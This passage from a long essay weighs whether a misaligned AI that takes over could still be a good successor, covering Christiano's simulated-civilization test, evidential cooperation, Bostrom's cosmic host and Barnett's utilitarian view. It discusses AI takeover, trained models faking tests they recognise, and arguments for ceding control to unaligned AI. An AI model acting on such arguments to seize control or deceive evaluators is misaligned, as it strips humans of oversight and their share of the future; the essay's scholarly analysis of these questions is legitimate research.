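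Christiano responds that the engineers could fake the parts of the simulation that are hardest to compute. Simulating a person who believes they have seen the result of an enormous computation takes about as much computing power as simulating any person, and far less than doing the computation. The engineers could therefore invent the results of the aliens' experiments and watch how the aliens react, repeating this for the whole range of results the aliens might have found. This seems to answer the objection about computing power, provided the invented results are believable to the experts who expected to produce them.

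The reader replied that this was still extrapolation. Long before AI does most of a civilization's thinking, the civilization's decisions become mixed up with the output of its computers, so there is no convenient point to stop and look. We also understand very little about how alien societies would work. The reader thought that predicting their behavior might be about as hard as alignment, and that anyone who could do it might be able to use the same skill to align an AI made from simulated evolution.

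Christiano thought this was much easier than the reader did, because the aliens would be no smarter than us and anyone able to rerun evolution could do a great many experiments on them. The engineers could vary the circumstances, study groups as well as individuals, and recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes its important decisions. He asked whether the difficult part was supposed to be understanding the aliens, catching them in a subtle deception, or judging whether their behavior was right.

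Deception seems the most serious of the three. The engineers need to know what a civilization would do when it is certain that nobody is watching, and complete records may not be enough, since historians still argue about the motives behind some fully recorded human decisions. But unlike historians, the engineers can rerun the same decision thousands of times without the aliens remembering it. A conspiracy would have to survive every rerun, including those in which the engineers question its members separately.

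The reader also wanted a formal theory of prediction, and suggested logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to the results of computations that haven't been run yet. But its known guarantees are weak, because the number of useful data points grows at best with the logarithm of the size of the thing being predicted. A system a thousand times larger gives only slightly more to learn from. Christiano replied that nothing so complicated was necessary. He said we could release a civilization with a probability equal to our estimate of the chance that it would follow this same scheme, and if it came up with a cleverer scheme, we could evaluate that then. This rule is circular in the same way as selective reversal.

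Another reader worried that the simulated civilization might build its own AI before the engineers had finished testing the civilization. The engineers would then be deciding whether to release that AI, which might be nothing like the creatures who made it. Christiano's plan avoids this by stopping the simulation early, but if the engineers stop it too early, the civilization may not yet have faced any revealing decisions. Humans in 1800, for example, had no settled view about ceding the world to simulated aliens. The engineers could describe the choice to a civilization at that stage, but its answer might be a poor guide to what its descendants would do two centuries later. The best time for the test is therefore just before the civilization could build powerful AI, but that is also when a timing mistake is most dangerous.

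### Control as a Markov chain

One of Christiano's readers modeled how control passes from heir to heir as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. Each state is a possible civilization, and the probabilities are its chances of passing control to each of the others. Some states are "sinks", which the process never leaves, and these represent a civilization going extinct, building an aligned AI, or preventing unaligned AI in some other way. The reader compared the model to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by how often someone following links at random would arrive at them.

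We must then choose, with limited information, whom to pass control to so that it usually ends up in a good sink, such as one that resembles our own success at alignment. The reader suggested looking for a group of civilizations in which enough members have some chance of solving alignment, those that don't solve it mostly pass control to other members, and outsiders can recognize members without simulating them in detail. This is a looser version of cooperating only with agents whose source code matches one's own, and the reader doubted that it was the best strategy.

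A simple case shows why the first two properties matter. Suppose that whichever member holds control has a probability *a* of building an aligned AI, which we value at 1, and a probability *d* of going extinct. With probability *l* control leaks to a random civilization outside the group, worth 0.2 as before. Otherwise it passes to another member, who faces the same probabilities. The value *V* of giving control to the group is then

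*V* = *a* + 0.2*l* + (1 − *a* − *d* − *l*)*V*,

which gives

*V* = (*a* + 0.2*l*) / (*a* + *d* + *l*).

If *a* is 0.3, *d* is 0.01 and *l* is 0.02, *V* is about 0.92, just enough to meet Christiano's standard for a good successor. If *a* falls to 0.1, *V* falls to 0.8, even though each member is as careful as before, because control now passes through almost eight civilizations on average instead of three, each of which might lose it. If *a* stays at 0.3 but *l* rises to 0.1, *V* is about 0.78. So even a group of scrupulously nice civilizations can be a poor successor if its members rarely solve alignment or are slightly careless about whom they trust.

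### From an evolved civilization to a trained AI

Christiano's scheme concerns civilizations that evolve on simulated planets, but Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) restates it for AI systems in general, including those that companies build. It gives two possible reasons for empowering the systems that pass: we may be in such a simulation ourselves, and the golden rule may apply. Forethought calls the idea "incredibly complicated" but thinks further analysis might show that there is something to it.

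Parts of the plan are easier with a trained AI. It already runs on computers, so it would have the speed and protection from ecological disaster that Christiano wanted in an heir. Producing it doesn't require simulating four billion years of evolution, and repeating a test on it takes few resources.

A trained AI is much harder to test realistically. Christiano's aliens believe they evolved naturally and that their choice is real. A trained AI may know that a company made it and that companies test their products. Its answer to a story about simulated aliens would then show how it responds to such stories, which may be very different from how it would act if it controlled a planet.

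The repeated tries also work differently. Forethought suggests that, as a last resort, developers could train several models under somewhat different conditions, test them all, and deploy the one that does best. This resembles picking one civilization in ten, and Forethought warns that it would always have a large chance of failing, for instance because the models might know what the developers were looking for and fake it. Picking one candidate in ten is at least a weak form of selection, and gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps, is a much stronger one. Forethought thinks gradient descent is somewhat more likely to produce a shallow fix that covers only the cases developers can test. Evolution never rewarded Christiano's aliens for passing his test, so their passing it would be better evidence of what they are like.

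The first premise of the updateless argument fails for a trained AI, which doesn't come from the same range of possible civilizations as we do. In the argument that we may be in a simulation, our even chance of being in one depended on other civilizations searching for heirs by simulating creatures like us. If they trained their heirs instead, the candidates in their computers would be trained AIs, and the argument would give us no reason to think we were among them. It would give us one only if some civilizations still evolved candidates and tested them by watching whether they would cede control to an AI the candidates had trained.

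## Evidential cooperation and the goals of distant AIs

Christiano's exchange requires someone to build a candidate, test it and release it, whereas evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies superrationality to agents so far away that neither side could ever signal the other. On this view, we should spend part of our resources on what those agents want. If some of them are AIs, an unaligned AI on Earth might do some good just by sharing their goals.

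### Helping agents we will never meet

Oesterheld proposed ECL in 2017 under the name multiverse-wide superrationality, in the same paper as the donation game with $5 and $2. His premise is that the universe is probably vast and contains many agents who reason roughly as we do. An ordinary infinite space would be enough, without parallel branches. Some of these agents want different things from us but, like us, care about what happens in places they can't reach. Evidential decision theory holds that a choice can matter because it is evidence about what other agents choose. If that is right, and our choices are correlated strongly enough with theirs, then we should expect more of these agents to help us if we help them.

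In Oesterheld's example, someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering lives in a world with little of it left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to everyone who shares her values, or she can build a happy society with art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Going by her own values, she should reduce the suffering. But an agent elsewhere who cares about art may live in a world that has plenty of it, along with wars, loneliness and blood sports, and could relieve that suffering with little sacrifice. If the two think alike, each can treat her own generosity as evidence of the other's. By the earlier rule that *cb* must exceed *k*, a correlation above one in a hundred would be enough to justify building the happy society.

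That calculation includes only two agents. In a large universe, many others also care only about suffering, and if she gives up her 1, they will probably give up theirs. So she has to compare how strongly her choice correlates with the choices of agents who disagree with her and how strongly it correlates with the choices of agents who agree. Most of the dispute about ECL is about the ratio of these two correlations.

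The absolute strength of the correlation matters less. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, the FAQ by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, argues that even if we have only a tiny chance of influencing each of a vast number of distant agents, we almost certainly influence many of them, as long as those chances are fairly independent. It uses an analogy from Oesterheld: if a box holds a million balls and each draw has a one in a thousand chance of producing a blue one, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls.

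The agents we help don't have to be the ones who help us. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. Nguyen and Aldred think Alice should help Charlie, whose choice is evidence about hers. Bob would then probably follow the same rule and help Alice, whose choice is evidence about his. If Alice helped Bob instead, Bob would probably help Charlie, and Alice would get nothing.

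But Oesterheld claims that we benefit only from helping other superrational cooperators. If we help agents who ignore this kind of reasoning, we learn that agents like us help them too, but we gain nothing from that because we aren't one of the agents being helped. ECL therefore gives us no reason to reward an AI that would never take part, or one that would cooperate whatever anyone else did. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot for much the same reason.

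Christiano connects ECL with the reversal condition. In emails that Nguyen and Aldred quote, he says ECL may give us strong reasons to be generous to other agents who do something like ECL. He says this fits the more ordinary idea of favoring those who would have been nice to us if our roles were swapped. He guessed that working out what ECL recommends and building a suitable AI might on average be 20% as good as building an aligned AI, though he later said this seemed too low.

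A committed causal decision theorist will reject all of this, but someone who is merely unsure may not be able to. The FAQ describes an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues that even a person who thinks evidential theory is probably false should often act on it. If the theory is right, each choice has far higher stakes, because so many correlated agents choose along with us. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with betting on philosophical views that one finds absurd, but they don't think anyone should be confident enough in causal theory to find evidential theory absurd.

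### Choosing a compromise without talking

Cooperators who can't communicate still have to settle on a compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem. He shows that unless the cooperators all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, they could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Suppose the cooperators in one world give up three units of suffering reduction for their last unit of art, while those in another give up three units of art for their last unit of suffering reduction. If the first group makes one unit less art and the second prevents one unit less suffering, the two worlds together gain two units each of art and suffering reduction.

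They also need to agree on the weights. One approach is to put all the utility functions on a common scale, for instance by giving them equal variance, and then add them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. He thinks the Nash bargaining solution is more promising. It maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what each would have had without a compromise, so nobody loses. Because it follows from plausible axioms, agents who can't talk to each other might arrive at it independently.

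Whether an agent gains from a compromise depends on its beliefs about the others. Treutlein groups agents into types by their values and circumstances, and writes *p*(*t′*|*t*) for the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to some other agent being of type *t′*. In a large universe, an agent can ignore what it achieves for itself at home, because the contributions of all the others are so much larger. A compromise then benefits type *t* if

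Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) *G*(*t′*) ≥ *p*(*t*|*t*) *L*,

where the sum runs over all the other types, *G*(*t′*) is what type *t* gains when an agent of type *t′* compromises, and *L* is what type *t* loses when an agent of its own type does.

Treutlein applies this to two types with equal resources, which each can spend on either set of values. If benefits rise with the square root of spending, and each type assigns the same probability to the other, the Nash solution works out as follows:

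| Probability that another agent has the other type's values | Share of resources each type spends on the other's values | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/8 | 2% | 1.0% |

Halving the probability from a quarter to an eighth cuts the gain to about a fifth, because each type expects to meet fewer partners and receives less from each. The gain shrinks more slowly if benefits rise with the logarithm of spending, since the first resources spent on a neglected value then do much more good.

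These probabilities can also cover doubts about whether other agents are similar enough for ECL to work. So an agent whose choices correlate mostly with the choices of its own type is in much the same position as one that thinks other types are rare.

Treutlein leaves some problems open. A group of cooperators can sometimes do better by abandoning the general compromise and making their own, and two agents who cooperate may leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The Nash solution also depends on what would happen without a compromise, which is unclear among agents who never negotiate. Treutlein proves that for evidential reasoners, any outcome that improves on purely selfish play for everyone can be an equilibrium, so, as with selective reversal, their rationality doesn't determine which outcome they reach.

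### How much more other civilizations should count

Finnveden's 2023 post *Implications of ECL* gives a simple rule for weighing different values. We count the agents who hold a given set of values, adjusting for how much power they have, and multiply by the average correlation between our choices and theirs. He applies this rule to people who think a good future has to get many peculiarly human things right, but that suffering is bad however it arises. Suppose ten times as many agents share their conception of suffering as share their conception of a good future, but those agents' choices correlate with theirs half as much on average. ECL then makes work to reduce suffering 10 × ½ = 5 times as valuable.

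Finnveden's companion post, *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, estimates how much more we should care about civilizations in general. Suppose we can either benefit our own values by *x* or benefit the values of a random civilization by 1. Let *v*ᵢ be the degree to which civilization *i* shares our values, and let *f* be the average *v*ᵢ. Without ECL, we should help the random civilization if *f* is greater than *x*.

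With ECL, we also have to consider the civilizations that copy our choice. Let *c*ᵢ be the probability that civilization *i* does so. If we help ourselves, these civilizations help themselves, which is worth *x*Σ*c*ᵢ*v*ᵢ to us. If we help a random civilization, they do too, which is worth *f*Σ*c*ᵢ. ECL therefore multiplies the value of helping others, relative to helping ourselves, by

Σ*c*ᵢ / Σ*c*ᵢ*v*ᵢ = 1 + *r*(1 − *f*)/*f*,

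where *r* is our average correlation with civilizations whose values we don't share, divided by our average correlation with those whose values we do. Civilizations that care only about their own region drop out, because they have no reason to take part and so *c*ᵢ is zero.

Finnveden then made up some numbers. He gave himself a one-third chance of ending up with simple values, such as a form of hedonism, that a third of evolved civilizations would share. Otherwise he would have complex values and care about benefits to other civilizations a tenth as much as benefits to his own. Together, these assumptions make *f* about 0.18. He felt "pretty clueless" about *r* and chose one third, which makes the multiplier about 2.5. He called these numbers terrible, and guessed that with much more thought he would end up with a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

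The multiplier is larger for people who care less about strangers. With *r* still at one third, it is 1.3 for someone whose *f* is 0.5 and 7.3 for someone whose *f* is 0.05. As with Christiano's wormhole, concern for others and correlation with them roughly add together, so correlation adds less for someone who already cares a lot.

Finnveden wanted the estimate for work on making misaligned AI behave better toward alien civilizations if we fail to prevent it from taking over. For example, developers might try to avoid giving an AI spiteful values or to stop it from making rash commitments early on. The range of 1.5 to 10 describes how much more ECL makes us value such work. It doesn't cover how valuable the work was before accounting for ECL, or whether anyone knows how to do it.

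### Distant AIs and their local stand-in

So far the partners have been evolved civilizations. Finnveden also considers distant misaligned AIs, whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended. If our choices correlate with theirs, ECL gives us a reason to serve their goals too.

Finnveden thinks our choices are less likely to correlate with those of distant AIs than with those of evolved aliens. An AI's mind probably differs more from ours than an evolved alien's does, and it faces different decisions. We are deciding how to build AI, whereas an AI that has taken over is deciding what to do with its galaxies. Finnveden discusses the question further in *Are our choices analogous to AI choices?*. He allows that on reflection he might find cooperation with AIs equally reasonable, but for now he considers the arguments for it weaker. He also doesn't expect misaligned AIs to control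 many more civilizations than evolved values do, so their numbers wouldn't make up for a weaker correlation. Including them would therefore at most double the value of work that benefits distant civilizations broadly.

Another obstacle, Nguyen and Aldred point out, is that a distant superintelligence might already know everything about us, including what we did. It could then regard our choice as fixed, so its own choice would give it no further evidence about ours and it would have no reason to cooperate with us. An updateless superintelligence might cooperate anyway.

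Even if the correlation is strong, ECL gives us no special reason to favor the AI that takes over here. We would be serving AI goals to get evidence that distant AIs serve ours, so the local AI's goals count only if those distant AIs share them. If it wants staples and no cooperating AI elsewhere does, its success benefits nobody who might be doing the same for us. But a paperclip maximizer on Earth would advance the goals of distant cooperating AIs if many of them want paperclips.

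ECL could give us some reason to be glad of the maximizer's paperclips even if the maximizer had never considered ECL and failed the reversal condition. Conversely, an AI could pass the reversal condition while having goals that no distant cooperator shares. A local AI that practiced ECL would still be better for distant civilizations than one that didn't, because it would spend some of its resources on what they want.

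Finnveden concludes that ECL lowers the priority of preventing AI takeover only slightly. He would be surprised if ECL gave us reason to value the goals of random AIs more than half as much as our own. The argument also doesn't apply to AIs that care only about their own region or have no interest in ECL, and there may be many of these. He therefore thinks ECL is unlikely to make work against takeover less than half as useful as it seemed before.

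These limits also make ECL unlikely to turn an ordinary misaligned AI into a good successor. If we value the AI's goals half as much as our own, a universe that fully satisfies them is worth about half as much as the aligned future, but Christiano's definition requires more than nine-tenths.

ECL also raises that bar a little, because it makes extinction less bad. Finnveden once estimated that if humans disappeared, aliens would never reach about a third of the space we would have settled. He also thinks intelligence is fairly likely to evolve again on Earth. If the chance that it doesn't is one third, about a ninth of the space we would have settled stays empty. If we value what aliens or a new species from Earth would do with the rest half as much as what we would have done with it, which Finnveden treats as generous, extinction is worth about 0.44 instead of zero, and a good successor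 must achieve about 0.94.

### Who our choices correlate with

All these estimates depend on *r*. If our choices correlate almost entirely with those of agents who share our values, *r* is close to zero, the multiplier is close to 1, and ECL recommends what we would have done anyway. A larger universe doesn't change this, because it contains more agents who agree with us as well as more who don't.

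DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks we are plausibly in this position. He argues that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs, or probably even advanced superintelligences.

Jim makes a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, though he considers DiGiovanni's version better. He agrees that everyone should in theory practice ECL but denies that this changes what we should do. He says two agents' choices correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. These conditions are demanding for humans, who may respond differently to the same argument depending on their mood or who presents it.

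Jim asks us to imagine Alice, who has just had lunch. Her choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma is much more likely to match the choice she would have made before lunch than the choice of a random superrational stranger on another planet. Agents who decide alike usually do so because they have a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. But a common origin also shapes what agents value, so most of those who decide as Alice does will want what she wants, and she has nothing to trade with them. A few may want something else, but she can't predict what, and if she guesses wrong, she makes a sacrifice for nothing.

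I think this is persuasive about habits and moods but less so about explicit reasoning. Hofstadter's schoolchildren don't need a common ancestor or the same taste in music to get the same answer. Finnveden similarly argues that people who mainly want to create a very good future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering have almost the same argument for caring about each other's values, so a person who accepts it gets evidence about both groups. But he also acknowledges that a choice may be especially good evidence about people in very similar situations, and that shared values may be part of what makes situations similar.

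Weighing these considerations, he guessed that his choices gave at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. If *r* is also 0.1 for civilizations, his earlier formula gives a multiplier of about 1.5, the bottom of his range. In Treutlein's square-root example, a ratio of one to ten would lead each side to give the other about 1% of its resources, for a gain of half a percent. So ECL can be correct and still matter very little, though the gain would be larger if returns diminished faster.

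Nguyen and Aldred respond to the objection that distant agents are too different from us and face different options. They suggest that an agent could make one abstract commitment, to do its best from now on to benefit the combined values of everyone it practices ECL with. A human and an alien could both make this commitment even if they carried it out in completely different ways. The response matters because unpublished work mentioned in the FAQ argues that differences in options are serious enough to make ECL irrelevant.

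In a comment on the FAQ, DiGiovanni answers that intending to help other values is different from making his future self do it. Suppose he later has a chance to help a broad range of values at the expense of his own. His choice would be evidence about agents in that concrete situation, but it isn't clear that the choice would also bring about the abstract commitment in agents like his earlier self. He could try to influence his future self, for example by joining communities with different values, but the more specific his plan, the fewer distant agents face the same decision.

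An idealized agent might avoid this difficulty by rewriting its values and arranging to restore them if the argument turned out to be confused. DiGiovanni says he is not such an agent. An advanced AI might be, but its choice would then mostly be evidence about other agents that can rewrite themselves, which humans can't do.

Nguyen and Aldred also suggest that even if our decisions correlate only with those of a narrow group, that group's values might be roughly representative of a much larger one, such as all civilizations that evolved. Jim doubts this, since whatever made the group's members decide as we do probably influenced their values too. The suggestion is more plausible for evolved creatures than for AIs. We know some of what evolved creatures come to care about from our own case, but we have no comparable example of an AI that took over its civilization and reflected on what it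 wanted. Finnveden therefore finds it very hard to tell which changes to a misaligned AI's goals would please distant AIs and which would make things worse.

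## Cooperative dispositions compared with good values

An AI that reciprocates still has goals of its own, which determine what it does with everything it doesn't owe to others. An AI has good values if we would be glad to see its goals achieved, a property that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* calls moral desirability. An AI can have either good values or a cooperative disposition without the other.

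### Four possible successors

| | Good values | Values we consider worthless |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Fills its share of the universe with things we value and helps other civilizations get what they want | Keeps every bargain, spends some resources on what its partners want, and turns the rest into paperclips |
| **Uncooperative** | Fills everything it can seize with things we value, and shuts other civilizations out | Turns everything it can seize into paperclips and breaks agreements whenever that pays |

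Almost everyone would accept a cooperative AI with good values and reject an uncooperative paperclip maximizer. The harder cases to judge are a cooperative paperclip maximizer and an uncooperative AI with good values.

Suppose an AI is devoted to friendship and music but would never have ceded control to anyone. It fails the reversal condition, but if it achieves 95% of what an aligned AI would have achieved, it is still a good successor by Christiano's definition. It might lose some value through wars or missed deals that would have helped both sides. Such AIs may also be uncommon, because good values usually include some concern for strangers, which gives an AI a reason to help them even if they can't repay it.

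A paperclip maximizer that keeps every bargain passes the reversal condition if it would have ceded control to us. Suppose it spends a share *h* of its resources on what its partners want, and we value those things at *v*, where the aligned future is worth 1. If paperclips are worth nothing to us, its future is worth *hv*. Even if *h* were 0.5 and *v* were 0.8, that would be only 0.4. Christiano's definition requires more than 0.9, so the maximizer can qualify only if giving it control is connected with something good happening elsewhere.

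### Directly and indirectly good successors

The maximizer isn't a directly good successor, but it could be an indirectly good one if ceding control to it is correlated with aligned AI gaining control elsewhere.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 nice civilizations in the earlier exchange share our values and the other 70 want paperclips. If they all keep their planets and accept a 10% risk of extinction, our values end up with 27 planets. If each cedes its planet to a random nice civilization, and the search takes no resources, our values end up with 30. A human civilization that takes part will usually have its own planet turned into paperclips, but three more planets overall will be the kind it wants.

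If we ceded only to candidates that share our values, the paperclip makers would have good reason to stop ceding to anyone nice. If they continued, those who share our values would get 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 51 planets, and the paperclip makers would get 49, when they could have had 63 by staying at home. Under selective reversal, they would also no longer count us as nice. Each group could instead exchange planets only among its own members. Those who share our values would then get 30 planets again, but our engineers would have to search through more than three times as many candidates.

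All of this gain comes from other civilizations, so if none of them cedes a planet to minds like ours, the maximizer's good character brings us nothing beyond the 0.4. The case is weaker for a trained maximizer than for an evolved one, because our decision about it gives us less evidence about whether other civilizations will cede a planet to creatures like us.

Christiano slightly preferred indirectly good successors, but he found the distinction muddled, partly because it is unclear how far behind the veil of ignorance we should go. We could imagine forgetting even our values and choose the policy that is best on average for all the values we might have had. Or we could keep our values and treat our choice as a way of influencing agents with different ones. He suspected that the difference might be only semantic.

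The two approaches give the same advice about the exchange of planets, but they can differ when the other side has nothing to offer. Suppose a maximizer could get twice as much value from our galaxies, by its standards, as we could by ours, assuming the two amounts can be compared. Suppose also that no agent like it controls anything we want. Someone who had forgotten her values would give the maximizer the galaxies, but someone who remembered hers would not.

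### Counting the golden rule twice

Someone who counts the golden rule both as a value and as a result of decision theory could become too generous. Suppose a woman feels that she should give up $1 to help an alien if the alien gets at least $3. She could explain this feeling by saying she values the alien's dollar a third as much as her own. She could also explain it without any concern for the alien, by saying there is a one in three chance that the alien's choice mirrors hers.

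If she adopts both explanations, she becomes much more generous. When she gives the alien *b* dollars, this is worth *b*/3 to her. With probability one third the alien does the same, which brings her *b* dollars and costs the alien $1, a loss she values at a third of a dollar. Helping is then worthwhile if

*b*/3 + (*b* − 1/3)/3 > 1,

which means that *b* must exceed about $1.67. She started with a feeling that supported helping at $3, and she now helps at little more than half that.

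Christiano replied that each explanation partly weakens the evidence for the other, just as learning that a sprinkler was on makes wet pavement weaker evidence of rain. If the woman attributes her feeling entirely to decision theory, and then concludes that aliens' choices hardly correlate with hers, she shouldn't simply stop caring about aliens. Losing that explanation makes the feeling stronger evidence again that she values them for their own sake.

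He didn't say which kinds of double counting he might endorse, but one of his readers suggested that we may already do it with friends and family. We love them, and we also gain from treating them well because they reciprocate. Few people would want to love their friends less after learning that friendship is useful. The comparison is less helpful with aliens, since we know from experience that we love our friends but have no such experience with aliens.

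### Good cosmic citizens

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) makes a broader case for valuing cooperativeness. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Its members could be galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. They may have developed norms for dealing with one another, and Bostrom argues that we would have reason to build AI that respects those norms.

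Some of his reasons are prudential, since the host may be able to affect things we care about. Others are moral. If everyone else in your sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to get your way. A guest may likewise have a reason to follow odd house rules. A good cosmic citizen would contribute to the wider community without asserting itself too much, and the norms might let it use part of its resources for its own purposes.

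Bostrom thinks it plausible that the host cares more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what the AI aims for. He thinks an AI's cooperativeness depends partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily it can be satisfied with resources. Humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A maximizer that values every paperclip equally is indifferent between the two, since both give it one galaxy's worth of paperclips on average. Even if it is perfectly honest, others would have to give up a lot to cooperate with it, because it always has a use for more resources. Forethought also lists diminishing returns to resources among the traits it would prefer in a misaligned AI, along with an absence of spite and "porous" values, which other agents can satisfy without giving up much.

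These traits could matter as a fallback, because Bostrom thinks it might be technically easier to give an AI goals that modest resources can satisfy than to align it fully with what humans want. But his argument doesn't generally favor unaligned AI. If alignment failures tend to produce many different goals that all require endless resources, he thinks the host may prefer that we solve alignment.

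*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom's proposal, describes the argument as a ladder of assumptions. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of these preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligent AI must be able to discover them. If each of these five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third. Some advanced civilizations might also not want to influence anyone. For example, they might shut down for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient.

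The critique also distinguishes norms from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it while losing almost nothing. We might be wise to obey such a rule, but it gives us a weaker moral reason than the passengers' shared wish for an open window does.

Even if the host exists and has real norms, an AI that is a good citizen of the host will be only as good for us as the host is. If most of the host's members want paperclips, an AI that defers to them will help make paperclips. Bostrom notes that an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Such restraint is admirable, but an AI that loyal to the host might not put humans first either.

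### Credit for a trained character

Cooperative agents seem to deserve moral credit for being cooperative. Moral credit is the praise or reward that an agent earns through its character, whatever the results. It is unclear whether an AI can earn moral credit for a cooperative disposition that its developers trained into it.

Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that guarantees the child will choose to. They might refuse because it would be overbearing, but still hope the child chooses the farm. Bostrom uses the example to explain why a powerful host might leave a decision to us. The example also suggests that a child who had received the serum would deserve little credit for loyalty to the farm.

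Training an AI looks rather like giving it the serum, since the developers adjust it until it behaves as they want. But parents shape character too, and Bostrom compares building a good cosmic citizen to raising a child to be a good citizen. We still give a kind woman credit for her kindness if her parents taught it to her. The important difference may be that she can examine what they taught her and decide whether to keep it, while the child given the serum will make the same choice whatever that child learns about farming. A trained AI might resemble either the woman or the child given the serum.

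An AI that can reconsider its cooperative disposition can also abandon it, so developers who want a reliable successor may prefer one that can't, even though it deserves less credit for cooperating.

Whether an AI deserves credit for cooperating probably has little effect on the value of the future. Two paperclip maximizers that behave identically would produce the same universe, even if one came to endorse cooperation after long reflection and the other cooperates because training left it no alternative. Someone who thinks it is good in itself for deserving agents to get what they want could prefer the first, but desert would have to raise the value of its future from 0.4 to above 0.9, which is a large increase for desert alone to make.

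An AI's motive still matters as evidence of what it will do later. Bostrom points out that some prudential reasons for respecting norms depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed civilization may no longer have. An agent that cooperates for moral reasons has less cause to stop cooperating as it learns more.

Rewarding cooperative agents can also encourage others to become cooperative. A trained AI didn't choose its disposition, so the incentive acts mainly on its makers, and only if they care whether their AI inherits anything.

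### Selfish values and cooperative strategies

An AI can be cooperative without being kind. One forum commenter suggested that humans and AIs might both conclude, after much reflection, that they should have selfish values but cooperate strategically with other strong agents. If we handed power to such AIs, they would cooperate with each other and with any other powerful civilization, and humans would get nothing. This leaves open whether any cooperative AI would make an exception for powerless humans.

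The commenter's example was a mind that ends up wanting as much pleasure as possible for itself. Humans might come to want the same for themselves, and we and the AI would then state our goals in the same words but want incompatible futures. Bostrom makes a similar point about the host. If every existing superintelligence wants a high reward for itself, none of them gains much when we build another that wants a high reward for itself.

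Another participant in that discussion argued that cooperation requires only a calculation of costs and benefits, including reputation and decision theory, and not friendship or compassion. He thought a universe without those feelings would be bad no matter how well its inhabitants cooperated. If he is right, an AI's record of fair dealing is very weak evidence about whether its future would contain anything we care about.

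An agent that always does what it says it will do can make credible threats as easily as credible promises. A maximizer could extort resources from weaker civilizations and then honor the resulting agreements. We would therefore want to know how it gets its agreements as well as whether it keeps them.

The most serious objection is that an unaligned AI might create much more suffering in the universe. One of Christiano's readers said they would be happy with such an AI if it didn't, but gave several reasons to fear that it would. Pain is widespread among animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to make a creature avoid damage. An AI building worker robots or simpler minds might give them pain for the same reason. Humans evolved empathy because they lived among other humans, whereas an AI with no rivals might have no use for it. The AI could create enormous numbers of sufferers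 without noticing or caring if very simple programs can suffer, though probably fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

The maximizer that keeps its bargains could still make its workers suffer. It made them and controls them completely, so it doesn't need to bargain with them. If the part of its future we value is worth 0.4 and its workers' suffering is worth −0.5, the total is −0.1, which is worse than extinction.

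However, cooperativeness could help if the maximizer has partners who care about suffering. Suppose workers that feel no pain would make 1% fewer paperclips than workers that suffer. A civilization that wanted to prevent the suffering would only have to offer the maximizer slightly more than that in paperclips elsewhere. An uncooperative maximizer would turn down the same offer if the two sides could not enforce it.

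Indirect effects can count against a successor as well as in its favor, and commenters disagree about how they add up. One guessed that about half the value of a future under misaligned AI would come from trade with distant civilizations and half from the AI itself. He guessed that trade might be worth 10% of our universe's value and doubted that civilizations would extort more than 5% of usable resources, but he was wildly uncertain about both. He also thought that, for the same amount of computation, incidental suffering would probably do far less harm than deliberately created happiness could do good. Another thought the expected value was negative, partly because he gave some weight to moral views that focus on suffering. He also feared that unaligned AI would compete with better-intentioned civilizations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere.

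### Value without reciprocity

Matthew Barnett defends the value of unaligned AI without asking whether it reciprocates. He regards the paperclip maximizer as a misleading stereotype, and he argues from total utilitarianism, which says that the best future has the greatest sum of welfare. On this view, satisfying a conscious AI's preferences is as good as satisfying a human's. Aligning an AI changes which preferences it has, but doesn't obviously change how much satisfaction the universe will contain.

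Alignment would matter more if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious, or more likely to create other conscious beings. Barnett doubts both. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests to him that consciousness arises fairly easily in sophisticated minds. He adds that few humans are total utilitarians, and that people mostly create conscious beings for other purposes, such as food. A desire for a luxury watch seems to him no worthier in itself than a desire for a paperclip, but satisfying either could make somebody happy.

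Barnett concludes that alignment work is plausibly close to neutral for a total utilitarian. He thinks it is clearly valuable for anyone who cares especially about the human species or people alive today, and he himself would prefer to align AI. But if he is right about total utilitarianism, a dishonest maximizer could produce a future just as good as an honest one would, and the reversal condition would test for the wrong thing.

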